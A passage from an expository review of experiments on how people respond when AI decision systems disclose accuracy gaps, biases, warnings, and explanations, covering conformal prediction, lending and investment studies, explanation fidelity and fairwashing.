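Withholding bad predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the diseases for which they still saw a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had. Training might help, but the experienced clinicians also differed from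 the others in age and profession.

The experiment gave withholding an advantage that no hospital could reproduce, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to decide which predictions to hide. If a real system withheld more predictions for group B, and clinicians reacted as they did in the experiment, more of the missed treatments would be in group B.

### Listing several possible answers

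Instead of hiding an uncertain output, a system can list every answer that is reasonably likely. *Conformal prediction* is a method for deciding how long the list should be. The developer takes past cases with known answers and gives each a score for how badly the correct answer fitted the model's output, for example one minus the probability that the model gave it. The developer then sorts the scores and picks a cutoff. For lists that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time, the cutoff is the score at this position, counting from the lowest and rounding up:

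position = 0.9 × (number of past cases + 1)

With 99 past cases, the cutoff is the 90th score. For a new case, the system lists every answer that scores below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, it lists every answer with a probability above 15%. The list will usually have one answer when the model is confident and may have several when it is uncertain.

If new cases resemble the past ones, the lists will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average. The average can again hide a gap. If group A makes up four-fifths of the cases and group B the rest, lists that contain the correct answer for 95% of A and 70% of B meet the target. The usual remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each group so that both reach 90%, which requires longer lists for B.

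Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether this remedy helps the people who use the lists. They recruited 600 people for three tasks: identifying someone's occupation from a photograph, identifying it from a short biography, and recognising an emotion in a recorded voice. Each person answered 50 questions, either alone or with lists made in one of three ways.

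The researchers measured how much the lists improved the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The table shows the improvement for the group that benefited most divided by the improvement for the group that benefited least, so 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Groups | One cutoff for everyone | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
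| Occupation from a photograph | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | Gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice | Gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate cutoffs made the benefit less equal in all three tasks. They raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people, but for photographs of older people the odds were 9% lower than with no help, though the drop was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the pattern to list length, because a shorter list narrows the choice more. In the photograph task, separate cutoffs increased the largest difference in average list length between age groups from 0.75 answers to 3.16.

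They therefore recommend lists of similar length for every group. In their own results, however, the benefit was as uneven (1.34) with the third way of making lists as with separate cutoffs, even though the third way produced lists of almost equal length for men's and women's biographies. Equal lengths would also mean that lists for the harder group contain the correct answer less often, so a 90% label would be wrong for that group.

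On a yes-or-no question, a list of more than one answer can only be "yes or no", which gives the user no more information than withholding the output would.

### Describing instead of recommending

The deployer can also change the wording of the output. A system that estimates a risk can report the risk or recommend what to do about it, and people may follow a recommendation more readily. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts.

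Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They had to send either medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Some participants got no AI advice. The rest got advice from either an unbiased model or one the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("you should call for police help") or a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence.

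Without advice, participants showed no significant bias. With the biased recommendations, the odds that clinicians called the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Odds 1.54 times as high would raise a 50% chance of a police call to 61%. People without expertise reacted similarly. With the biased flags, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias.

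A result that is significant with one wording but not the other does not prove that the wording made the difference. For clinicians' decisions about African-American men, the 95% intervals overlap widely (1.06 to 2.25 for recommendations, 0.76 to 1.65 for flags). The results on how closely people followed the advice are much clearer. When the biased model recommended calling the police, the odds that clinicians did so were 2.8 times as high as when it did not. The biased model's flags had no detectable effect.

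Good advice also had less effect when it was given as flags. Among clinicians, the unbiased model's recommendations multiplied the odds of a police call by 2.7, while its flags multiplied them by only 1.6. People without expertise hardly responded to its flags. A deployer that switches from recommendations to flags therefore gives up some of the system's benefit for everyone in order to limit the harm to one group. This is worthwhile if users decide well on their own, as these participants did. However, the summaries stated race and religion openly, which may have put participants on guard. Subtler cues, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed biases that the experiment missed.

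Users also won't learn from a flag worded this way that the system is less reliable for some people, so those who need to know still need an explicit warning.

### Writing the warning

US judges have received such warnings about COMPAS, software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing but required five written warnings with each report. One was that some studies had raised questions about whether the software disproportionately classified minority offenders as high risk. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate such tools and tend to anchor on a score once they have seen it. Judges also can't tell from the warning about minorities how much to discount a particular score.

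A hospital can do better if it has good test results. Suppose the results are those of the earlier example with 10,000 patients, where group B is now patients over 80 and group A is everyone younger. A vague warning might read:

> This software may be less accurate for some patients. Please use your clinical judgement.

A doctor can't tell from this which patients it concerns or what to do differently. A useful warning depends on the result. For a positive result in a patient over 80, it could read:

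> About half of positive results in patients over 80 are wrong (120 of 240 in testing, likely range 44% to 56%). In younger patients, about 1 in 10 is wrong. Before starting treatment, ask a specialist who has not seen this result to assess the patient.

For a negative result, the risk is a missed illness:

> About 1 in 10 patients over 80 with a negative result has the disease (80 of 760 in testing, likely range 9% to 13%). In younger patients, the figure is about 1 in 40. Do not rule out the disease on this result alone. If the symptoms suggest it, refer the patient to a specialist.

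Each version names the group, the kind of error, its size and its uncertainty, and gives an instruction, which the warnings in the hotel review task lacked. The versions use counts because there is some evidence, though thin, that people use frequencies better than percentages. Age is a convenient trigger because the software can read it from the patient's record and show the warning only where it applies. If one patient in ten is over 80, nine in ten results will appear without a warning, so doctors are less likely to tire of it. The hospital should add a separate notice for groups on which nobody has tested the software.

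The figures in the warning also depend on how common the disease is. In a clinic where one in 20 patients over 80 has it, instead of one in five, the same error rates would make about 83% of positive results wrong. The clinic might then decide not to use the software for patients over 80.

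## Experiments on what people do when told of a bias

People who work with a biased AI system tend to take on its bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people screened résumés from white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, they selected candidates from every group at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time.

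Several researchers have tested whether a warning prevents this. Some told people that a system gave two groups unequal outcomes, for instance by approving fewer women for loans. Those results are limited evidence about accuracy gaps, because a system can approve fewer women without being wrong about them more often.

### A lending model biased against women

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people in the US to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. Each profile came with a prediction from a model that favoured men. The profiles came from a real lending website, whose data did not include gender because US lenders are not allowed to consider it. So the researchers invented a gender for each applicant and trained the model on records in which 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time.

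For 119 participants, the profile showed the applicant's gender, so the bias was direct. The other 231 saw the applicant's college instead, and the model marked down applicants from women's colleges. This bias was indirect because college was a *proxy feature*, an input that is not a protected trait but is correlated with one.

Each participant judged ten applicants, read a disclosure, and judged ten more. In each set of ten, the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women. Its approval rate for women was 67% of its rate for men, and US anti-discrimination guidelines treat anything below 80% as evidence of a problem. The disclosure explained this rule and gave the model's figures. About half of the participants who saw colleges also got a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others who saw colleges read only that a system can discriminate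 through such associated features, such as postcode for race.

More than half of the participants also saw an explanation with each prediction, a set of bars showing how much each feature counted for or against the applicant. The table gives the effect of each change on two measures. The approval ratio is women's approval rate divided by men's, and the fairness rating is how fair participants considered the system on a five-point scale. Statistically significant effects are in bold.

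| Change | Approval ratio, direct bias | Approval ratio, indirect bias | Fairness rating, direct bias | Fairness rating, indirect bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | **−0.13** | **−0.10** | **−0.89** | +0.11 |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Bias and college link disclosed, no explanations | – | +0.06 | – | **−0.42** |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | +0.09 | **+0.10** | −0.01 | **−0.43** |
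| Bias and college link disclosed, with explanations | – | **+0.16** | – | **−0.66** |

Explanations alone made decisions less fair. People who could see that gender counted against an applicant rated the system much less fair, but they followed it more closely and approved fewer women. When the explanation showed that attending a women's college counted against an applicant, some participants wrote that the applicant had not gone to a good college.

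Disclosing the bias without explanations had no significant effect on either measure. Also disclosing the link between college and gender made people rate the system as less fair but did not significantly change their decisions. Decisions became significantly fairer only when people received both the disclosure and the explanations, and only for the indirect bias. With the college link disclosed as well, participants approved 10 percentage points more women than before.

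Goyal and colleagues suggest that people learn from a disclosure that a model is biased, but not which predictions to overturn. An explanation helps identify those predictions by showing when a women's college counted against an applicant. One participant who had not seen the chart suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to recognise a discriminatory prediction. Some who had seen the chart could not remember which colleges were coeducational. A few trusted the model regardless, including one who wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

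The improvement mostly undid the harm that the explanations had caused. People given explanations and full disclosure had an approval ratio only 0.03 higher than people given neither, and the difference was not significant. A lender that shows no explanations would therefore have little reason to expect that adding explanations and disclosure would make its decisions fairer.

The experiment is also weak evidence that disclosure fails without explanations, because the groups without them had only 45 to 51 people each. Under full disclosure, the 95% interval for the change in the approval ratio runs from about −0.04 to 0.16 without explanations and from 0.09 to 0.23 with them. By a rough calculation, the two effects do not differ significantly. Women's approval rate rose by 8 points without explanations and by 10 points with them.

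The experiment also had no group that judged the second ten applicants without a disclosure. Between the two sets, everyone answered a question about whether the system was fair to both genders. Practice or the question itself could therefore have caused part of the change.

### Choosing between a fair and an unfair model

A hospital or bank can also act on a warning by choosing a different system. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of choice with an investment game. In the main experiment, 1,326 participants each played 48 rounds, choosing one of two models to invest with each time. One model earned the same return for men and women. The other usually earned more on average but favoured one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women.

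Women chose the fair model 48.7% of the time and men 35.9%. In their written reasons, women more often said they had compared the returns for men and women, the strategy that most often led people to the fair model. Gaba and colleagues did not investigate why men and women differed.

People also chose the fair model more often when they read the returns as text (49.8% of the time) than when they saw them in bar charts (34.8%). Gaba and colleagues think that written numbers make it easier to work out the difference between the genders, and that a chart draws attention to the tallest bar.

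The advantage of text over charts did not hold up well in a follow-up with 410 people, which tested eight wordings and four chart designs. People chose the fair model slightly more often with charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments are not comparable, because the follow-up used only a few of the original combinations of returns. If so, the advantage of text depends on the returns involved, and a designer can't assume that replacing a chart with a sentence will make people care more about a gap.

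The size of the bias had a larger effect in the follow-up. The fair model returned 50% to everyone. Participants chose it 58% of the time when the biased model returned 85% to one gender and 35% to the other, but only 26% of the time when the biased model returned 65% and 55%. In the second case, however, the biased model returned more than the fair one to both men and women.

In another experiment, with 209 people, the researchers placed the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the bar charts, sometimes the wrong one.

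| Where the warning appeared | Share of choices for the fair model |
|---|---|
| No warning | 38.0% |
| Above the biased model | 54.2% |
| Above the fair model | 25.4% |

A false warning therefore led people to avoid the fair model, even though the chart beneath it showed equal returns for men and women. The true warning could also lead people to choose a model that was worse for both genders, because the biased model paid everyone more in half of the comparisons.

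The warning gave no figures and did not say which gender the model was unfair to. A label like this is especially risky when the evidence for a gap comes from a small test, such as the one on 60 patients from group B in the earlier example. If the gap turns out to be due to chance, the label may have pushed doctors towards a worse product.

The participants received the same payment whatever they chose. Like the buyers in the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, they chose a whole system instead of deciding which of its outputs to trust.

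### Unequal outcomes and unequal accuracy

No accuracy gap was disclosed for the lending model or the investment models. The lending model's approval ratio of 0.67, like the impact ratios in New York's hiring law, does not measure accuracy. A model that made no mistakes would have had the same ratio, because men and women in the data repaid at different rates. Participants who read the disclosure learned that the model approved fewer women, but not whether it was wrong about women more often.

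Fairer decisions in this experiment were therefore not necessarily more accurate. When people with explanations got the full disclosure, their approval ratio rose but their estimated accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. Goyal and colleagues intended the repayment records to represent a history of bias, and a lender might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy to correct it. A doctor who learns of an accuracy gap wants instead to make fewer mistakes about the patients for whom the system is less accurate.

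The investment game comes somewhat closer to telling people about a gap in accuracy. Gaba and colleagues told participants that more accurate models earned higher returns on average, so some may have taken unequal returns to mean unequal accuracy. But participants never saw how often a model was wrong about men or women, and they could not overrule any of its decisions.

People told of unequal outcomes also have an obvious way to correct them. If a model approves too few women, they can approve more. People told of an accuracy gap don't know what to correct unless they also learn which kind of error is more common. The lending experiment therefore can't show whether people would correct the right outputs after learning of an accuracy gap. It does show that people can come to see a system as unfair without changing their decisions, and there is no obvious reason this would happen only with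 unequal outcomes.

### Showing people the accuracy for each group

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed people accuracy by group but asked them only about fairness. The 85 participants read about an AI system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems.

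| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

When the two separate models were equally accurate, or when participants had no accuracy figures for them, people preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed in accuracy, people often judged the final system that preserved the gap to be fairer. In the example, that system is less accurate for Race B than the system at the top of the table and no more accurate for Race A, so accuracy alone can't explain the preference.

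Publishing a gap may therefore make it look natural. A reader who sees 88% and 78% side by side may conclude that cancer is harder to detect in Race B, when the cause could be faulty labels or too little data. Stating the cause might prevent this, but the findings on causes are hard to interpret. Tong and colleagues report that people accepted differences more readily when the differences matched the amounts of training data, but less readily when they blamed imbalanced data collection.

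The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists in an electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories, and LinkedIn groups for data scientists. Such people are more likely than typical users to know that a model may be less accurate when it has less data. They also did not have to decide whether to use the system or follow its advice, and the lending experiment shows that a fairness rating may reveal little about those decisions.

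### Reassuring people about the training data

Developers sometimes describe their training data instead of reporting accuracy by group. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) tested how people react to such information in an experiment with 597 participants. Participants who saw signs that the training data or its labellers were racially diverse tended to see the data as representative. Those who saw it as representative expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more.

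That trust may be misplaced, because diverse data do not guarantee equal accuracy, as the X-ray models trained only on women showed. A statement about diversity could raise trust in a system that still has a large accuracy gap, particularly if the developer does not publish accuracy by group alongside the statement.

The experiment also tested the effect of inviting users to give feedback. People who were invited felt more in control, and those who felt this way were more willing to rely on the system. This could be another misleading source of trust, since asking for feedback does not make the current model more accurate. When the system's performance was unbiased, White participants found it less usable with the invitation than without it.

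People who think well of a system's training data do not seem to trust the system more once they see clear evidence of bias. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a prototype described as able to read emotions from faces. Participants first saw a sample of its training images, with either accurate labels or many wrong ones. Some then saw racially biased results, some saw unbiased results, and the rest saw none. People who saw accurate labels found the data more credible and therefore trusted the system more, but not when its results were biased.

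Chen and Sundar had considered the opposite outcome, in which a good first impression leads people to excuse the bias as an exception. The result is mildly encouraging for disclosure because it suggests that evidence about performance can outweigh reassurance about data. But about 80% of the participants were white, so we learn little about how the people such a bias disadvantages would react. Outside an experiment, someone would also have to collect the results and compare the groups before users could see such a pattern.

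### Warning people that a system makes mistakes

A deployer that has no figures by subgroup can still warn people that its system is sometimes wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants diagnosed a fictional disease from images of tissue, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 images. It was right for 50 of them and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light.

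The system therefore had an accuracy gap between types of image, not between groups of people. It was 83% accurate overall, with 100% accuracy on most types and 0% on one. None of the warnings identified that type. In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. In the other two experiments, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

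After the 60 images, the researchers switched the AI off and asked participants to classify 25 more. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of image the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Information about the AI's mistakes | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
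| 2 (198 people) | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the only significant difference was between people who read "20% wrong" and people who read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the stage with the AI on. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. These results point towards Vicente and Matute's conclusion that it is better to emphasise a system's errors than its accuracy, but do not establish it.

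The general warning cut errors by nearly half in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, although the procedure was almost the same. With or without the warning, people who used the AI were wrong about roughly a third of these images, compared with 4% for people who worked alone. The task was easy, so nearly all of the extra mistakes came from following the AI.

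In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants who used the AI reported noticing errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Even so, many followed it on the images where it was always wrong. People can know a system's overall error rate and still not recognise when they should overrule it. Describing where the AI tends to fail, as Cabrera and colleagues did, would at least have told participants which cases to check.

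Some people kept making the AI's mistakes when they no longer had its help. In the third experiment, those who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the affected images, compared with 6% for those who had never used it. People who had received the warning did not make significantly more errors than those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected them, but the warned group's error rate was also not significantly different from the unwarned group's.

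People made these later mistakes within minutes of using the AI, so the experiments can't show how long the habit lasts. If it lasts in real work, doctors at a hospital that stops using a system for one group of patients may at first judge those patients less accurately than they did before the hospital adopted the system.

### When a disclosed figure helps

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that an accuracy figure did change people's decisions. They paid people to detect lies in transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. Three contestants each claimed to be the same person, and two were lying, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. Participants read five transcripts and made their own guesses. They then saw an AI adviser's guess for each and could switch to it or keep their own.

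The advisers were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Some participants learned their adviser's accuracy and others did not.

| Adviser's accuracy | Results when people did not know the accuracy | Results when people knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Significantly worse than their own guesses | No longer worse |
| 40% | Slightly worse, but not significantly | No better than their own guesses |
| 60% | Significantly better than their own guesses | Also significantly better |

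Disclosure made people rely less on the two weaker advisers but had little effect on how much they relied on the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues' explanation is that people already expected an AI adviser to be fairly good at the task, so only a low accuracy figure changed their expectations. This may also explain why people in the loan experiment by He and colleagues behaved much the same whether or not they knew that the system was 75% accurate.

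If this explanation is right, a group's accuracy figure will affect users most when it is much lower than they expect. A doctor who assumes a system is about 90% accurate for everyone might barely change how they use it on learning that it is 86% accurate for patients over 80, but might stop relying on it for those patients if the figure were 50%.

The lie-detection task was easier than dealing with an accuracy gap in two ways. Participants had already made their own guess, so anyone who distrusted the adviser could use that instead, whereas a doctor who sees the system's output before forming an opinion has no earlier answer to use. The disclosed figure also applied to every guess the adviser made, so participants could ignore a bad adviser altogether. With an accuracy gap, they would have to ignore the same adviser for some groups and follow it for others.

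### Whether the people a system serves badly stop using it

The investment game gives some evidence about this, because participants saw how each model treated their own gender. The table shows how often they chose the fair model when investing for themselves.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model favoured their own gender | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Biased model favoured the other gender | 49.6% | 68.5% |

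Men and women were both much more likely to avoid a bias when it worked against them. Even so, men chose the model that favoured women about half the time, and women chose the model that favoured men about a third of the time. This was often sensible, because the biased model could still pay them as much as the fair one, or more. When both models paid the participant's own gender the same but the biased one paid the other gender more, men chose the biased model 69.3% of the time and women chose it 41.4% of the time.

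Race may affect such reactions as well. *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, by Kim, Lee and Oh, reports an experiment with 604 people in which participants' views of a biased automated decision depended on whether it discriminated against them or someone else. This effect differed between white participants and people of colour. The experiment measured opinions of the decision, which may not predict whether people would stop using the system.

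Leaving was also unusually easy in the investment game, because participants saw the returns for their own gender in every round and had an alternative on the same screen. Patients and job applicants rarely choose the software that assesses them, so they depend on someone else to act on the disclosure.

Gaba and colleagues also asked some participants to invest for a client whose gender they did not know. When the biased model favoured their own gender, participants chose the fair model more often for a client (38.3%) than for themselves (21.7%). When it was biased against their own gender, they chose the fair model less often for a client (50.1%) than for themselves (59.0%). People choosing for a client were thus less selfish than those who stood to gain from the bias, but they also took less care to avoid it than those who stood to lose from it.

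## Whether explanations of an output reveal a model's weaknesses

A company can call its system "transparent" because the system explains each output, even if the company has never published accuracy by group. "Transparent" can refer to three kinds of information, which are used to answer different questions.

| What people can see | What they can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The model's workings, such as its code and parameters | How it turns an input into an output |
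| An explanation of one output | Which inputs mattered in this case |
| Statistics on past performance | How often it was right, and about whom |

Only the statistics can show an accuracy gap. Suppose the hospital model from the earlier example is a single rule that marks patients as positive if their blood test result is above 50. A patient aged 60 and a patient aged 85 both have a result of 62. The explanation for both is "positive because 62 is above 50", which is complete and correct. But of the patients marked positive, 90% of the younger ones are ill and only 50% of those over 80 are. A doctor can't work out these rates from the explanation, or even from the rule, because they depend on how many earlier patients marked positive turned out to be ill.

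*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, demonstrates the problem using two models that classified short biographies as a professor's or a teacher's. One model relied on words about the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance". The researchers chose 14 biographies on which the models gave identical answers, including the same mistakes. Both models misclassified three of the four women professors as teachers, but none of the three men professors.

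Six hundred people then judged the biographies with a model's recommendation, and some also saw the words the model relied on. Those who saw gendered words rated the model as less fair than those who saw job-related words did, although it made the same mistakes in both cases. Neither explanation helped people spot the mistakes. People were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences were not significant. Always following the model would have been right 57% of the time.

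The explanations did affect whom people were wrong about. Without explanations, people mistook women professors for teachers 19 percentage points more often than men professors. The gap grew to 24 points when the explanations used job-related words and shrank to 10 points when they used gendered words. About half of the drop from 19 to 10 points came from people making more mistakes about men.

### How to calculate an explanation

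A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of why a model gave an output, produced after the fact by a separate method. A common kind lists how much each input counted for or against the result. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 50 on this formula:

score = 20 + 0.8 × income in thousands of dollars − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years in current job

One applicant earns $40,000, has missed two payments and has been in her job for three years. Her score is 38, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant scores 60. To explain the gap, the bank multiplies each input's weight by the difference between her value and the average.

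| Input | Applicant | Average | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($1,000s) | 40 | 50 | 0.8 × (−10) = −8 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −10 × 1 = −10 |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | 2 × (−2) = −4 |

The contributions add up to −22, the difference between 38 and 60, and missed payments counted most. The bank could also correctly explain the result by comparing her with someone who earns $60,000 and is otherwise average. Income would then contribute −16 and become the main reason.

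A complex model, such as a neural network, has no fixed weight for income, because the effect of income can depend on all the other inputs. Two popular methods approximate such a weight. *LIME* makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. *SHAP* adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output.

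These approximations leave things out. Suppose a model adds 20 points only for applicants who have both a high income and no missed payments. If an applicant has both, SHAP credits each factor with 10 points. A reader might wrongly conclude that a high income adds 10 points even for applicants who have missed payments. Methods also simplify in different ways, and Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) warn in *Explanation Bias is a Product* that different methods can give very different explanations of the same input.

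### Fidelity, and how it differs between groups

*Fidelity* measures how closely an explanation matches the model. Many methods explain a model by building a simpler one that imitates it, and then:

fidelity = cases in which the imitation and the model give the same answer / all cases

High fidelity doesn't mean the model is right, because a perfect imitation of a model that is wrong about half of group B would be wrong about the same people.

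Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested whether fidelity differs between groups. They used four public datasets to predict who earns more than $50,000, which law students pass the bar exam, which intensive care patients die, and which defendants reoffend. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two methods that imitate a whole model instead of explaining one output at a time.

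They measured the gap in two ways. Suppose fidelity is 95% for a group of 800 people, 90% for a group of 100, and 70% for another group of 100, which makes 92% overall. The *maximum fidelity gap from average* is the overall figure minus the worst group's, which is 22 points here. The *mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups* is the average difference between pairs of groups, which is 16.7 points here because the differences are 5, 25 and 20. The table gives the results for LIME explanations of neural networks.

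| Prediction | Groups compared | Maximum gap from average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 6.9 points | 20.6 points |
| Bar exam | Race | 21.4 points | 12.2 points |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

The gaps were large in two datasets and small in the other two. When Balagopalan and colleagues replaced the neural networks with much simpler models, no LIME gap on these measures exceeded 2.4 points, probably because LIME's simple formulas fit such models better. Small groups do not always get the worst explanations. Judging from the two income figures, the group with worse explanations made up about two-thirds of the people in that dataset.

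SHAP showed no gaps between groups when it used every input, but gaps appeared when it used fewer. Developers often leave inputs out because short explanations are easier to read. Training the imitations to focus on difficult cases narrowed some gaps but did not eliminate them.

A fidelity gap can exist without an accuracy gap, and vice versa, but it can hide unequal treatment from someone who examines only the explanation. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while its imitation approves 55% of men and 50% of women. The 20-point difference then looks like 5 points. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that such a discrepancy always equals the difference between the imitation's average errors for the two groups. Here the imitation is 5 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women, which accounts for the missing 15 points.

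The effect of unequal fidelity on real decisions is unknown. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer and estimated that it could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applications. But they took their assumptions about how people react to explanations from a study of a different task. In MIT News' *In bias we trust?*, Balagopalan recommends telling users about fidelity gaps. A doctor would then have to keep track of gaps in both the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations.

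### Correct details that mislead

An explanation can also mislead people when everything in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate on records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate, because about 220 more Black men passed than failed. A table of errors by race and sex would have shown that the model was wrong about every Black man who passed.

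Correll and colleagues recruited 83 people online and asked each to predict whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where its developers worked. Some also saw statistics on the model's overall accuracy. Others saw these statistics, charts of the candidate's grades and other characteristics, and profiles of three similar past candidates.

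The added details were correct, but they suggested that the model considered grades, which it ignored. The profiles of past candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

People who saw all the details agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with an average of 69.5% in the other two groups. Their over-reliance, measured as a share of errors, was 89.3%, compared with 75.3%. They also trusted the model more than people who saw the least information did. Of the 28 people with the least information, 12 reported a possible problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other groups, and nobody worked out the model's rule.

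The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had fewer than 30 people. The fairness results were also weaker than the agreement results. Participants rated the model on race, gender, overall bias and ethics, but only the race ratings differed significantly between groups. The participants were members of the public, so admissions staff might react differently. The researchers also chose details to display because they were misleading, and left out any measure of how much each input mattered, which would have shown that the model used only race and gender. The results are therefore a reason to distrust a display full of irrelevant facts, but they are little evidence about explanations that identify the inputs a model used.

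### Fairwashing

A dishonest company could choose its explanations to hide discrimination. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title term as promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice her income, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she had belonged to the favoured group.

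Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a company could automate this. Their program searches for short lists of rules that imitate a model but look fairer than it is. It looks for lists with a low value of:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and a higher λ favours shorter lists.

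They tried the program on a model that predicted high incomes for men 13 percentage points more often than for women. The best list of rules agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases but showed a difference of only 5.8 points. Gender dropped from the second most important input to the last. The program did less well with a model that predicted reoffending. It cut the apparent racial difference from 17 points to 8, but the rules agreed with the model in only 74.8% of cases. An auditor who required 90% agreement would have rejected these rules and accepted the misleading ones about income.

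Bias was even easier to hide in explanations of single outputs. The researchers selected 2,634 cases in which the model had predicted a low income for a woman and had treated men and women similar to her differently. In every case, the program found rules that gave the model's answer but treated similar men and women equally. A woman who used a legal right to an explanation could receive such rules and have no way of knowing that the model was biased.

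Fairwashing may also be hard to detect. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that misleading explanations worked for new cases and could be reused with other models. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) examined hate speech detectors whose training had made words about race look unimportant in explanations. This could convince users that a detector was unbiased, but some explanation methods still revealed its bias.

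Honest explanations can also hide bias. In the lending experiment, some mentioned an applicant's college but not her gender. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that data on a model's behaviour cannot establish whether its explanations are fair without further assumptions about cause and effect.

An auditor with access to the model can avoid much of this by running it on test cases and counting the outcomes for each group. Fairwashing changes only the explanation, so it does not affect that count.

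### Where explanations help

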